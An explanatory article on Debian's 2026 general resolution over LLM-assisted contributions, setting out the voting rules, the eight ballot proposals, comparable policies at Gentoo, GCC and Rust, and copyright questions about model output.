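# Arguments in Debian's 2026 debate over banning LLM-assisted contributions

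## What was Debian deciding, and how does it decide?

In August 2026 the members of Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, voted on whether people may contribute work made with large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and generate text or code. They rejected a ban and adopted a statement that neither endorses nor prohibits these tools. The statement encourages contributors to disclose their use of LLMs but doesn't require it.

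Voters chose among eight texts. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the official record of the vote, labels them Proposals A to H, while the ballot listed them as Choices 1 to 8. Any rules in them apply to direct contributions, meaning work that people do for Debian itself, such as packaging, Debian's own tools, documentation and translations. Most of the code that Debian distributes comes from outside projects such as the Linux kernel, which Debian contributors call upstream. None of the eight would have excluded upstream software because its developers had used AI.

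### How a change gets into Debian

Debian is a software distribution whose volunteers take programs from their original developers, known as upstream, adapt them so that they install and update together, and publish the result. They organise this work into source packages, each of which holds the upstream code plus the files that volunteers write to build it, install it and record its licence. In *Making Things Happen in Debian* (2026), Andreas Tille, who led the project until 2026, counted 41,583 source packages in late August. The project had 1,045 full members at the time, or about one for every forty packages.

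Every package has a maintainer, the person or team responsible for it. Suppose a user notices that a mail program installs its configuration file in the wrong place, and writes a fix. The user sends the fix to Debian's bug tracker or proposes it on Salsa, the platform that hosts the code of nearly all Debian packages. The maintainer reads the fix and may accept it, rework it or take no action. A maintainer who accepts the fix builds a new version of the package, signs it cryptographically and uploads it. Debian's servers check the signature, and the package goes into a branch called "unstable". If no serious bug turns up there, it moves to "testing", from which Debian makes its stable releases.

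A full member's upload of an existing package normally needs nobody else's approval, so the only person who reads an AI-assisted change before upload may be the person who prompted the model. Simon Richter (2026), a member who later seconded the ban, argued in March that AI use would force Debian either to vet people more strictly before giving them upload rights or to create a process in which other developers approve each contribution.

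Brand-new packages are the exception. They wait in Debian's NEW queue until a team has checked, among other things, that their licences allow Debian to distribute them. One of that team's tools set off one of the quarrels of February 2026.

Maintainers also have a lot of say over their own packages. Other members can upload a fix without the maintainer, a practice Tille dates to 1996, and since 2018 they have been able to take over a neglected package after waiting periods of 21 and 10 days. Tille nonetheless listed loosening this ownership among the things he had failed to change. A maintainer who dislikes LLMs can therefore reject AI-assisted patches to their own packages but has little control over how other maintainers work, so anyone who wanted a single rule for everyone had to take it to the whole project.

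Only Debian Developers, the project's full members, can vote on such a rule. Many contributors are not Developers. Some are Debian Maintainers, a lesser status that lets them upload particular packages but not vote (a "maintainer" in the ordinary sense can have either status, or neither). Jean-Pierre Giraud (2026), in *New Debian Developers and Maintainers (January and February 2026)*, welcomed three people to each group. Newcomers with neither status need a Developer to upload their work.

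### The Social Contract, the guidelines and the vote

Two documents set out Debian's purpose. The Social Contract, which dates from 1997, contains the project's founding promises, including to remain free software and to put its users and free software first. The Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), which are part of the contract, are the tests that a work's licence and source must pass to enter the main archive. For instance, people must be able to modify and redistribute the work, and a program must come with its source code. Neither document mentions AI, but both camps appealed to them.

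A general resolution (GR) is a formal project decision made by a vote of all Developers. Any Developer can propose one, but with a membership of this size, five others must second it. Other Developers can then add rival texts to the same ballot on the same terms. A Developer who seconds a text wants it on the ballot but may not prefer it. Tille, for example, seconded both Proposal B, which would have allowed AI-assisted work under conditions, and Proposal H, which urged contributors to avoid LLMs on climate grounds.

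Voters rank the options. One of these is always "None of the above", and every proposal has to get past it twice. The first hurdle is the quorum. Debian takes half the square root of the number of Developers and multiplies it by three:

3 × (√1045 ÷ 2) ≈ 48.5

At least 49 voters therefore had to rank a proposal above None of the above. The second hurdle is the majority, the ratio of voters who ranked the proposal above None of the above to those who ranked it below. From the proposals that clear both, Debian picks the one that beats each of the others in a two-way comparison of the rankings, a rule known as the Condorcet method. (If no option beats all the rest, a further procedure breaks the circle. Nobody needed it this time.)

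The majority a proposal needs depends on the kind of decision it makes, and the ban differed in this respect from everything else on the ballot. Section 4.1(5) of Debian's constitution lets the Developers issue statements and non-technical policy documents by general resolution. An ordinary position statement needs a simple majority. Changing the Social Contract or the DFSG requires a 3:1 majority, meaning that at least three voters must rank the change above "None of the above" for every one who ranks it below.

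The two kinds of text also differ in how easily they can be changed later. Proposals B and E, which cite section 4.1(5), both add that the project's position "may evolve as time passes" without another general resolution, so a consensus on the mailing lists could be enough to change it. Removing a clause from the Social Contract takes another 3:1 majority, so a ban placed there would have been hard to adopt and just as hard to soften when the law or the tools changed.

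Proposal A was deliberately written in a form that needed more than a simple majority. It states that LLM contributions already conflict with documents Debian has ratified, and offers the new clause "to remove all doubt". Proposal G would also have banned generative AI output as a direct contribution, but needed only a simple majority.

### From 2024 to the quarrels of early 2026

Tiago Bortoletto Vaz made the first attempt to settle the matter in May 2024, when he posted *A policy on use of AI-generated content in Debian* (2024) to the debian-project mailing list and asked the project to discuss it and decide. Gentoo, another Linux distribution, had just banned AI-generated contributions over copyright, quality and ethics. Bortoletto Vaz agreed with that reasoning and feared that AI-generated content was already doing harm in parts of Debian.

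Nothing came of that discussion. One argument against acting was that Debian could hardly settle the copyright questions before the courts did, and would seldom be able to tell whether upstream authors had used AI. On this view, Debian should deal with a licence problem when somebody credibly reported one, as it does with any other. When Bortoletto Vaz brought the discussion up again in February 2026, Lucas Nussbaum, who had by then drafted a resolution on the same subject, had forgotten it. Nussbaum (2026) replied with a link to an AI-written summary of the old thread, and warned that he had not checked it.

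Smaller disputes followed. In November 2024 somebody posted an AI-written digest of the debian-devel list to the list itself. Steve McIntyre asked for no more "hallucinated summaries", and Branden Robinson (2024) replied to McIntyre that the prose was "deadly dull". In 2025 Developers argued over whether AI models themselves can count as free software in the archive.

In January 2026, a technical thread on debian-devel about recording Git identifiers in package uploads turned into an argument about AI. Ian Jackson called generative AI an environmental disaster, a criminal conspiracy with Debian among its victims, an investment scam and a theft from creators, among other things. Nussbaum answered that anyone who wanted to ban AI-assisted contributions should perhaps propose an official policy. In *"AI" is fractally terrible and should be beyond our pale*, Jackson (2026) was incredulous that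 Debian should need a policy against using such a thing. "Fractally" here means at every scale. Much of the message condemns AI on broad moral grounds, but Jackson also complained that the companies behind these tools were taking down Salsa and other Debian servers with the programs they use to collect training data.

Sean Whitton (2026), in a reply to Jackson, said he probably agreed about the harms and asked Jackson to stop directing anger at Nussbaum. In the summer, Jackson put forward Proposal C, which asked contributors to avoid LLMs, and Whitton was one of its seconders. Nussbaum put forward Proposal B.

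February's complaint was about a piece of Debian's own software. At the start of 2026, the job of checking new packages passed to a separate group, the DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team (DFSG Team). A list message on the new delegation (2026) names the five Developers whom Tille, then still leader, appointed to it. One of them, Reinhard Tartler, announced new tooling whose immediate purpose was to "get the queue down", as quoted in LWN's *Debian DFSG Team announces new dashboard and queue processes*. The tooling included a public dashboard, where Debian Wiki's *The DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team* directs people to follow reviews.

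On the dashboard's own page, Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue*, the team promises to cite the specific guideline, licence conflict or policy violation behind every rejection, and to leave public notes where a package has stalled. The page links to the source code on Salsa but doesn't explain how the team wrote it.

On the voting list, the charge against this tool appears in a subject line, "DFSG-new-queue is AI-generated". It heads a message of 26 February by Thorsten Glaser, a Developer and fierce opponent of AI, who was resubmitting his own proposal from the year before. Glaser (2026) did not discuss the dashboard's code or offer any evidence about it. Identifiers in the message's header trace the exchange back to 15 February, though the subject line may be newer. The charge is therefore good evidence of the mood in Debian that month, but not of how the dashboard was made. It would still have stung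 a little, because the team judges whether everybody else's packages are legally clean.

### The February draft, and whether a vote was premature

On 18 February, Nussbaum published his draft, *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), in which he wrote that "recent discussions" suggested the project needed to find out where it stood through a general resolution. He did not say which of the many discussions he meant. Debian's index of the debian-project list (2026) includes, for example, a thread from the same month in which Pierre-Elliott Bécue invited discussion of AI-generated content, and another in which Glaser expressed disbelief that a discussion was even needed.

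The draft would have allowed AI-assisted work under seven conditions. Some of its wording came from the policies of the Linux Foundation, Fedora and Matplotlib. Nussbaum disclosed that he had used AI tools to improve the draft, and that one of them had suggested the seventh condition, on keeping confidential information out of AI tools. He planned to collect comments for a couple of days and then formally submit the draft.

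Nussbaum got many comments. Debian's index of the debian-vote list (2026) shows 67 messages from 29 people by 28 February. Some thought a vote was premature, for reasons that had as much to do with the project's cohesion as with AI. They argued that a vote at this point would be extremely divisive, even schismatic, and that Debian was better off while people could still talk than after a majority had ruled. Another reply in the thread (2026) agreed that it was "too soon for a GR" but still offered suggestions for Nussbaum's text.

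One answer to this was that other organisations had already decided. The Apache Software Foundation, the Linux Foundation, Eclipse, Mozilla, OpenInfra, Fedora and the LLVM compiler project all had policies or guidelines on AI-assisted contributions. These examples show that it was already possible to write a sensible rule. They are less reassuring about the risk of a split, because an organisation can adopt a policy without asking a thousand volunteers to take sides. Fedora's policy, for example, comes from its council.

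Nussbaum said he did not want to rush, but he saw little use in rehashing the arguments. In an exchange with Whitton on 19 February 2026, he proposed that members agree to disagree about AI in general and work out how to cooperate anyway. Whitton, a critic of LLMs, thought the time for that had probably come, so opinions on timing did not depend only on opinions of the technology.

The better argument for deciding early came from Richter, on the sceptical side, who pointed out that Debian has few ways of reacting to a bad upload and that all of them are heavy-handed, such as taking away somebody's upload rights and making them pass the entry checks again. That gives Debian a reason to say beforehand what it expects. Waiting also favoured Developers who wanted to use LLMs, because they could go on doing so while there was no rule. Those who objected could only complain, which some did at the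 expense of individual colleagues. The 2024 point about the courts still held against deciding early, at least for copyright. A position statement open to later revision partly addresses that worry, unlike a clause in the Social Contract.

On 3 March Nussbaum explained that his February draft had dealt only with direct contributions "because that's what was attacked". Richter quoted these words back to him in a reply. Despite the impression its title gives, the draft was at least partly a defence of people who already used these tools in their Debian work and had been criticised for it. Nussbaum did not take it to a formal vote that spring.

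### July and August 2026

On 22 July, Matthias Geiger, a Developer, and Jesse Rhodes submitted a resolution titled "Ban LLM contributions from Debian" (Linuxiac, *Debian Developers Debate Ban on AI-Assisted Contributions*, 2026). This became Proposal A. Two days later, Nussbaum submitted a revised version of his February text, which became Proposal B.

Geiger based his rationale on grievances that were already months or years old, including the unclear copyright in LLM output, the load on reviewers and the scraping of Debian's servers. He named no incident that had brought the question back. He credited some of his ideas and wording to a discussion at GNOME, the desktop project, and to the AI policies of Gentoo and the code-hosting site Codeberg. Bortoletto Vaz had pointed to the Gentoo policy as an example two years before. Unlike in February, somebody now had a finished text and enough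 seconders to force a vote.

The formal discussion opened on 23 July and, after an extension, closed on 13 August. Six more proposals joined the ballot in those three weeks. Four of the eight proposers (Nussbaum, Bécue, Marc Haber and Holger Levsen) had already written in the February thread, but months later they still had not agreed on a common text. Voting ran from 15 August to the end of 28 August (UTC).

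## What would each proposal have allowed?

Only two of the eight proposals would have kept AI-generated code out of Debian. Proposal A would have excluded anything people wrote with a model's help, and Proposal G only what the model itself produced. Under the other six, people could have kept contributing AI-assisted code, although C, F and H asked them to avoid it. C would also have forbidden them to let a model write their messages.

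The table follows the wording on Debian's vote page. Nussbaum published his own comparison, *Debian General Resolution* (2026), which he generated with AI and which carries a warning about possible errors. It contains a few errors. For example, it lists disclosure as "required" under B and D, but both texts use "should". Its notes also list F and H among the statements that Debian could revise without another vote, but only B and E contain the sentence that permits this.

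| | Proposer | Barred | Discouraged | Disclosure | May a maintainer refuse AI-assisted work? | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Matthias Geiger | Direct contributions written "with the use or assistance" of LLMs or other generative AI | Nothing further | No rule, since no such work could come in | Would have to | New clause in the Social Contract |
| **B** | Lucas Nussbaum | Using tools that send non-public or sensitive information to "untrusted providers" | Bulk changes without prior discussion | Contributors "should disclose" when a tool generated or substantially assisted a significant portion | Not mentioned | Statement |
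| **C** | Ian Jackson | Messages to people drafted with an LLM's help | All use of LLMs in Debian work | Any use "must be disclosed" | Yes, and may ban it completely | Supplement to the Code of Conduct, plus requests |
| **D** | Pierre-Elliott Bécue | Using cloud-based AI with sensitive or non-public data | Nothing, though Debian "does not endorse or recommend" AI assistants | AI-assisted work "should be marked as such" | Not mentioned | Guidelines, with no constitutional power cited |
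| **E** | Marc Haber | No tool as such | Uploading AI output without human review | Encouraged, not required | Not mentioned | Statement |
| **F** | Tobias Frost | Nothing | Generative AI, "where practical" | Encouraged as "a courtesy", not required | Yes | Statement |
| **G** | Gard Spreemann | Generative AI output as a direct contribution | Nothing further | No rule | Would have to refuse AI output | Project decision, with no constitutional power cited |
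| **H** | Holger Levsen | Nothing | LLMs, "where practical" | "we appreciate the disclosure" | Not mentioned | Statement |

Where the entry is "Not mentioned", a maintainer could still have refused the work, because none of the eight texts removes maintainers' existing power to reject a patch. C and F would have explicitly supported maintainers who refused work because it was AI-assisted. Under C, a contributor who ignored a maintainer's ban would also have broken Debian's conduct rules, while F left such disagreements to the project's "existing collaborative processes".

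Several of the proposals overlap considerably. Wouter Verhelst (2026), in *Programming and GR 2026 002*, went through all eight before voting and could not see why B and D were separate. They differ mostly in minor points. Only B deals with bulk changes and a tool's terms of service, and only D makes allowance for autocompletion that a contributor may not realise is AI. Levsen's request in H to avoid LLMs has almost the same wording as Frost's in F, but Levsen gave the climate as the reason and left out Frost's sentence on maintainers' freedom to refuse. Even a careful voter could confuse such similar texts, and Verhelst wrongly thought that F included some requirements to label AI-assisted work.

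### One patch under eight texts

Suppose a contributor finds an old package whose build file, `debian/rules`, uses commands Debian has replaced. The contributor asks a model to modernise the file, edits about half of the result, and sends it to the bug tracker with a covering message the model also drafted.

B, D, E, F and H would all have allowed both the patch and the message, though the contributor's obligations would have differed. Under B, the contributor should understand the whole file, check that the tool's terms don't restrict the file's use in Debian, and disclose the tool's part in it, for example with an "Assisted-By:" line in the commit. The message would also need a disclosure, because B covers mailing list posts and bug discussions.

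Nussbaum's February draft of this rule asked for disclosure only when a significant portion of the code came from a tool "without manual modification". The half of the file that the contributor left alone would probably have counted, but someone who had edited every line would not have had to mention the tool. The ballot version also covered work that a tool had "substantially assisted", so editing every line no longer avoided disclosure.

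D would have worked much the same way. Contributors would have had to be able to explain and defend the patch, and would have been expected to mark it in the commit message or changelog. Bécue also wanted contributors to add any signatures themselves and to submit the work explicitly, so an AI agent could not have completed a contribution on its own.

Under E, which Debian adopted, contributors should understand, review and test AI output, and change it where appropriate. Editing half of a file is therefore not enough if the contributor hasn't checked the other half. Disclosure is optional, as it would have been under F and H. Both of those proposals expressed a preference for working without LLMs, though Levsen added that H condemned the use of LLMs and not the people who use them.

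C would have produced the oddest result. The generated build file would have been unwelcome but allowed, provided that the contributor disclosed the model's part and the maintainer had not banned such work. The covering message would have been a conduct violation unless moderators made a narrow exception, because Jackson wanted people to write their messages to each other without any help from an LLM. Jackson said a complete ban on LLM output was impractical as long as many upstream projects took a different view. Debian has more control over the conversations on its own lists.

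Under A, the patch would have been inadmissible however much the contributor edited it, since "use or assistance" covers both halves of the file. It is less clear whether A would have barred the message. Geiger's list of what the ban covered includes official communication from Debian but not everyday bug reports, though he described the list as non-exhaustive. Spreemann was more explicit in G, which names messages, bug reports and patches, and so would have kept out the message and the untouched half of the file. G's effect on the edited half is unclear because it has no rule for when edited LLM output stops counting as LLM output.

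### Which technology, and which uses?

The eight texts use different terms for what they regulate. A, C and H refer to LLMs, though A adds "other generative AI tools". D, E, F and G refer to generative AI. B refers to "AI-assisted contributions", which Nussbaum explained in brackets as work that an LLM partly or fully generated.

Allbery had raised this problem in February, at the start of the discussion of Nussbaum's draft. Allbery thought "AI" was a marketing term with almost no meaning left, and that its meaning changed too often to base a lasting policy on. People applied it to conventional programs that involved no training, and some apparently serious people even applied it to ecosystems and the physical universe. Allbery considered "LLM" a better term, but would have liked people to be more specific even when using that one.

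Nussbaum did not think the particular technology mattered much. He replied that his draft was about automated tools for analysing and generating code, and as an experiment he wrote a version that named no technology. He then asked how far those who wanted a hard line would apply their objections. If Debian objected to the computing power that AI needs, should it also stop running automated tests? If it objected to commercial control, should it also reject GitLab, the partly proprietary product behind Salsa, or a contributor's non-free text editor? If it wanted no assistance of any kind, it would have to consider spellcheckers and syntax highlighting too.

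This argument works better against some reasons for a ban than against others. Someone who objects to the electricity LLMs use does need to explain why automated testing is different, even if only because it uses less. But objections about uncertain origin and the work of review don't apply to a spellchecker, because it doesn't write twenty lines of build instructions for someone else to review. A policy that names no technology also leaves out how LLMs in particular are made and what happens when people use them. Whitton made a similar objection in a passage that Aigars Mahinovs quoted, saying that these were the sceptics' concerns.

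Whitton sided with Allbery on the word, and asked Nussbaum to distinguish between five uses of LLMs:

- searching and analysing code
- reviewing code
- making prototypes
- refactoring, which means restructuring existing code without changing what it does
- writing production code

Other Developers could then have proposed options that allowed some of these and not others. Nussbaum didn't see the use of this as long as the tools generated content that ended up in Debian. Whitton answered that somebody might accept an LLM as a fancy find-and-replace but still want to keep generated code out. Whitton admitted that Debian could not detect a refactoring done that way, but said members wanted to vote on what they actually believed was acceptable.

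In his next message, Nussbaum argued that all the problems of AI-assisted coding are present as soon as a patch adds lines, so a refactoring calls for the same responsibility as new code. He meant this as a reason not to sort uses into categories, but it also implies a clear boundary of the kind he had said would be very hard to draw: a model may help with anything, so long as none of its lines end up in the patch. Proposal G drew roughly that boundary in the summer. It did not include the exception for refactoring that Whitton, who seconded it, had wanted, because the rewritten lines would still be the model's output.

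In the same message, Nussbaum offered to rule out "vibe coding", by which he meant describing what you want to a model and never really looking at the code it writes. He thought his condition about understanding one's changes already covered this, and he wanted to leave room for quick demonstrations. No proposal on the ballot used the term. Proposal E came closest, calling "blindly accepting" AI-generated material inconsistent with Debian's practices.

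Others suggested defining the scope of a policy differently. Mahinovs thought the term "LLM" was already outdated, since a product like Claude combines several models with other software, and preferred rules about kinds of output, such as patches, tests and documentation. Gunnar Wolf pointed out that "AI" also covers the trained data in some chess and image-editing packages, which this discussion was not about. Nussbaum raised the possibility of sorting tools by how free they are, from a proprietary agent with a closed model to an open-source agent with a model that people can host themselves. He doubted that this would help, and noted that no other organisation with a similar policy had done so.

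Pappacoda wanted clear limits without a ban, and later seconded Proposal C, which fits that description fairly well. Haber thought it would be interesting if contributors committed the LLM's raw output to the Git history first, so that others could see how much of the final product was human work. Haber's own Proposal E doesn't include anything like this.

Allbery is hard to place on either side. Allbery (2024) saw no need for a new policy against low-quality AI output, because Debian could already ask people to stop sending it. In 2026 Allbery seconded proposal D, which accepted AI-assisted work, F, which discouraged it, and G, which barred AI output. Perhaps Allbery wanted to get some well-drafted choices onto the ballot.

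### Proposal G and the policies behind it

Spreemann's proposal G defines generative AI by its output, which is "of a nature that would ordinarily be produced and consumed by humans". This separates a language model from a compiler, which mostly produces instructions for machines, but not from an old-fashioned program that fills in a template. The definition therefore still depends on the word "AI", and Allbery's objection still applies to it.

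G would have barred this output from entering Debian directly, but left contributors free to use a model to "explore, research, analyze, critique". A maintainer could have asked a model why a package fails to build, read the explanation and then written the fix. Spreemann's reason is that when a model's text is itself the contribution, the extra care and work often fall on people other than the one who prompted it, whereas bad advice from a model first wastes the time of the person who receives it. Bad advice can still lead to a bad patch, but a person has at least had to write each line.

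Verhelst read Proposal G as allowing someone to get a solution from a model and then write an independent version of it. Proposal A seems to rule out even this, because the model would still have assisted.

The two proposals based their scope on different projects' policies. Geiger credited Gentoo's policy, among others, while Spreemann credited the policies of the programming language Rust and of GCC, a widely used collection of compilers.

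Gentoo's policy is the oldest of the three and by far the shortest. In *AI policy approved*, Górny (2024) announced that the Gentoo Council had passed it unanimously on 14 April 2024. It forbids any content created with the assistance of "Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools", a phrase that does not appear on Debian's 2026 ballot. Like Proposal A, it applies even when AI only assisted, and it exempts upstream software. Andrey Rakhmatullin pointed out this exemption in February after Arian Ott cited Gentoo to support an argument about the stability of Debian's whole archive.

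But Gentoo's council can revisit its decision if somebody makes a case for a tool that poses no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. Geiger's clause has no similar provision, and the only later change it mentions is an extension to upstream projects. Verhelst criticised A for this. He thought the present state of LLMs was disastrous, but saw no technical reason why it had to stay that way.

GCC's *AI Policy*, adopted in July 2026, bars any "legally significant" contribution that includes or derives from LLM-generated content. It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* puts the threshold at about 15 lines, citing the GNU project's guidelines for maintainers. Below that, GCC's maintainers may accept LLM output if the contributor has marked it, and they may accept test cases of any length. Contributors can also use models to do research, debug, find bugs and help review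 patches, as long as they don't include the output in what they submit. The policy is provisional, and GCC will review it by the start of 2027.

The word "derived" matters because, according to Linuxiac's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code*, the policy also covers code that a person has edited or rewritten after a model produced it.

Rust's policy is longer and narrower. It covers only the five teams that ratified it and one important repository, which holds the compiler and standard library. Nelson (2026), who wrote the original text, explained in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that Rust works by consensus and has none on AI, so neither a complete ban nor a general permission was possible. The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* sums up its approach in a rule of thumb that closely resembles G: people may use LLMs to analyse, check, suggest and review, "but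 not to create".

Rust does allow some LLM-created code as an experiment. A reviewer must agree beforehand to look at it. The change must include thorough tests and must not alter critical parts of the compiler unless its author is a member of the Rust organisation. The author and reviewer must both commit to understanding the change fully, and the author must disclose the LLM's role. If more than half of the changes merged in a six-week window are LLM-created, Rust stops merging LLM-created changes for at least ten days and until the share falls below half. People must write documentation and compiler error messages, apart from trivial changes. They must also write comments and the descriptions that accompany a change, but they may quote an LLM in these if they mark the quotation clearly.

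The Rust policy also settles the question that G left open. Text that an LLM generated remains "originally created by an LLM" however heavily a contributor edits it. A contributor may still have a model generate several solutions, learn from them, and then write something from scratch.

The modernised build file shows how far G departed from the policies that Spreemann drew on. Gentoo would reject both the file and the message. GCC would reject the file if it was long enough to be legally significant. Rust might accept the file if a reviewer had agreed in advance, but not the message. G would have barred both, whatever their length and whatever a reviewer had agreed to. It would have barred even a one-word typo correction from a model, a trivial change that both GCC and Rust would accept. G required no disclosure, whereas GCC asks for an "Assisted-by:" tag on any commit with LLM-generated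 content and Rust asks for disclosure of nearly everything that others will see.

In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* (2026), the discussion thread for Rust's new rules, a contributor asked whether the rules banned dictating code to a speech-to-text program that uses an LLM to correct misheard words. Such a ban would be a serious problem for people who can't easily type. The same person asked about more advanced autocompletion. Rust's policy treats completions like any other LLM output, on the expectation that most will be trivial. GCC exempts screen readers, translation, and help with spelling and grammar, as long as the contributor verifies the result.

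Neither A nor G has an exemption like GCC's. C's moderators could have granted one for messages, and D would have let contributors decide when autocompletion needed a label. So Nussbaum's remark about spellcheckers had some merit. GCC has shown that a project can separate what it bans from what it allows, but it needed a list of exceptions to do so.

### Confidential data and bulk changes

Proposals B, D, E and F each have a clause on confidential information. An embargoed security report, for example, describes a vulnerability that everyone involved has agreed to keep secret until a fix is ready. A Developer who pastes the report into a hosted chatbot has passed it to the company that runs the chatbot, even if no code from the chatbot ends up in Debian.

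In his February draft, Nussbaum told contributors not to use generative AI with sensitive material at all. By the time of the ballot, he had narrowed this to tools that send data to "untrusted providers", so a model running on a Developer's own computer would have been allowed. He did not define "untrusted". Bécue's proposal D made no exception for trusted providers, and would have kept embargoed information, personal data and discussions from Debian's private mailing list away from all cloud-based AI.

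Under E, contributors should keep non-public material, including passwords and cryptographic keys, from reaching third-party AI services "unless such disclosure has been explicitly authorized". Haber did not specify who can authorise disclosure. In F, Frost asked only for "particular care" with external services.

A, C, G and H have no such clause, though Levsen listed privacy among his concerns in H. The gap matters most in G because it expressly left people free to use a model for research and analysis, which is the most likely way for an embargoed report to reach a chatbot. Debian would have had to rely on whatever secrecy rules it already had.

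Only B and E deal with bulk changes. Suppose the contributor with the modernised build file now has the model do the same for 400 packages. Each patch might be harmless, but somebody would have to read every one. Debian already expects people to talk to the project before they report the same bug against many packages. Nussbaum's B would have extended that expectation to bulk changes and to anything an AI system generates autonomously, which could include a single patch. Haber's clause in E applies to large automated changes, whether or not a model was involved.

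Both clauses end with the same sentence, under which a human should oversee any such process and remain accountable for it. But B would have called only for the contributor to discuss the 400 patches before starting, whereas E calls for "prior discussion and consensus", so the contributor is supposed to wait until others have more or less agreed.

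## Does AI output meet Debian's copyright and licence rules?

Each of those 400 packages contains a file called `debian/copyright`, which lists the copyright holders of the package's files and the licence under which Debian distributes them. It can be very short, like the one in Debian's *testing copyright* (2026), which lists one copyright holder, Niels Thykier, and one licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), for every file in the package. A contributor who used a model to write half of a build file needs to know whether an entry like that is still true.

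Whether AI output meets Debian's copyright and licence rules depends on three questions that participants in the debate often conflated: whether anyone owns copyright in the output, whether it copies a copyrighted work from the model's training data, and whether the company that runs the model restricts what customers can do with the output.

### Who owns what a model writes?

Arian Ott, who is not a Debian Developer but works at an organisation that builds or researches AI, argued in February that Debian needs every contribution to be correctly copyrighted or licensed. Ott wrote that AI-generated material can't be copyrighted in the EU because a machine cannot create original work as people do. Listing the contributor as the copyright holder would therefore have no legal effect there.

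The law in the United States is similar. The US Copyright Office registers a work only if a human created it. In a January 2025 report on generative AI, the Office concluded that writing prompts does not, by itself, give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. They can still hold copyright in their own changes to the output, or in a creative arrangement of it. In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. The case was about a picture whose owner had listed a machine as its only author.

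Theodore Ts'o (2026), a long-time Linux kernel developer, didn't see why a lack of copyright should trouble Debian. He replied to Ott that public domain code has no copyright either, and that a person who changes AI output can arguably claim copyright in the result. He added that neither of them was a lawyer, and that Debian should get advice from one who would say which countries' laws it covered.

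Ts'o was right about the main point. The DFSG require that people be allowed to use, change and share a work, and if nobody owns it, nobody can use copyright to stop them. But Debian would lose the power to set conditions. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms, and this requirement can be enforced only because somebody holds the copyright. A company could take the half of the build file that the model wrote and ignore the GPL. That hardly matters for a build file, but it would matter more for a large program that Debian had written mostly by prompting. To be accurate, the contributor would have to claim copyright in `debian/copyright` only for the lines they wrote, though few people could say afterwards which lines those were.

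Debian was already unsure how far copyright covers packaging that people write themselves. In February 2026, the same month as Nussbaum's draft, Soren Stoutner started a thread called "Is Packaging Copyrightable" on the debian-project list, during a dispute about whether strict licences on packaging files were bad for the project. Those who thought packaging is copyrightable argued that two people packaging the same program independently would never produce identical files, so the work must involve creative choices. They also pointed to the hours it takes, which is a weaker argument because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that effort alone does not make a work copyrightable. A minimal `debian/rules` file is about three lines long and looks the same in a great many packages, so it seems unlikely that anyone could hold copyright in it.

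A similar problem had come up in June 2024, when a contributor questioned the licence of the packaging for web-mode, an add-on for the Emacs editor. Thomas Koch had written the packaging and apparently never licensed it. Either Koch had kept all rights, in which case Debian's version of web-mode had never been free software, or the packaging was too unoriginal for copyright. Stoutner thought the general licence line for the whole package covered Koch's files too, even if Koch had probably not meant it to. Someone replied that nobody could infer Koch's intention from the line if it was probably a mistake.

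### Can the output infringe somebody else's copyright?

A more serious risk is that Debian distributes code it has no right to distribute. In a comment under LWN's *Parts of Debian dismiss AI-contributions policy* (2024), Glaser called everything that generative models produce a mechanical combination of their inputs, and therefore a derivative work that needs permission from the owners of the originals. Glaser also said the models could not supply the right attribution or licence. Glaser's *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025) asked Debian to adopt the same view as a rule for its archive.

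A commenter on LWN's *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025) objected that nobody can sue over "one of these millions of works", and that a plaintiff has to name an original and show which parts of it were copied. Glaser replied that looking at only one work was a fallacy, because the sum of a model's outputs derives from the sum of its inputs, but accepted that anyone suing would have to establish the similarity work by work. That settles most of the question for Debian, because it distributes particular files rather than the sum of a model's outputs.

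Mahinovs took nearly the opposite view. In April 2025, in a passage quoted in a reply on the voting list, he argued that training creates a legal "firewall", so that a model is not a derivative work of its training data. The reasoning is that training turns documents into statistics that no longer resemble them, and that copyright can't pass through a stage that contains nothing protected. That may fairly describe how a model learns to write an ordinary loop, but it doesn't cover cases where the model outputs a recognisable copy of somebody's program.

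Christian Kastner (2026), who later seconded Proposals B and E, looked for a middle position. He thought authors could claim rights in a model's output only if it had some meaningful relationship to their works. Jonathan Dowland, a sceptic in the same thread, answered that the model itself is that relationship, a very complex mapping of input to output. Kastner replied that he would accept that his file derived from somebody else's if that person could show an actual mapping between the two, and he acknowledged that models had memorised and reproduced protected works. Otherwise he saw no derivation. He argued that models write simple loops well because they have statistics on billions of them, not because they copied any one. In his view, every input affects every output in Dowland's sense, just as everything a programmer has read affects what they write. In another message, he said there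 was "an ocean" between such tiny influences and a derivative work.

Models can copy, so the question for Debian is how often they do. In March 2026, in a discussion about using LLMs to rewrite existing programs, Ts'o mentioned that researchers had got 96% of a Harry Potter novel out of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those researchers were trying to extract the book, though, unlike a maintainer who wants a build file modernised. LiCoEval, a 2024 benchmark that is closer to ordinary use, found that even the best models it tested produced code strikingly similar to existing open-source code in about 1% to 2% of cases, and that most models failed to give the correct licence for such code. The models are now old and the tasks were not packaging, so the percentage does not apply directly to Debian. But somebody who generates hundreds of functions for one of Debian's own tools should expect some of them to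 closely resemble existing code.

### What have the courts said?

Kastner remarked that rulings so far had mostly favoured the LLM side, which was a fair description of the best-known American decisions on training. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta, holding in the cases before them that training language models on books was fair use, an American exception to copyright. Neither case involved a model that gave its users substantial copies of the books, so the rulings don't settle what happens when a patch to Debian contains somebody else's code.

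The lawsuit over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, sounds closer to Debian's problem. In 2022, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI for reproducing their open-source code without the notices its licences require. Their main claim relied on an American law against removing copyright information. The judge dismissed it in 2024 because they had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code, but he let them appeal on whether the law requires identical copies. Their claims that the companies had breached open-source licences went ahead. A win for the companies on appeal would settle what counts as removing a notice, but would leave open whether a near-copy infringes copyright, because the programmers did not bring an ordinary infringement claim.

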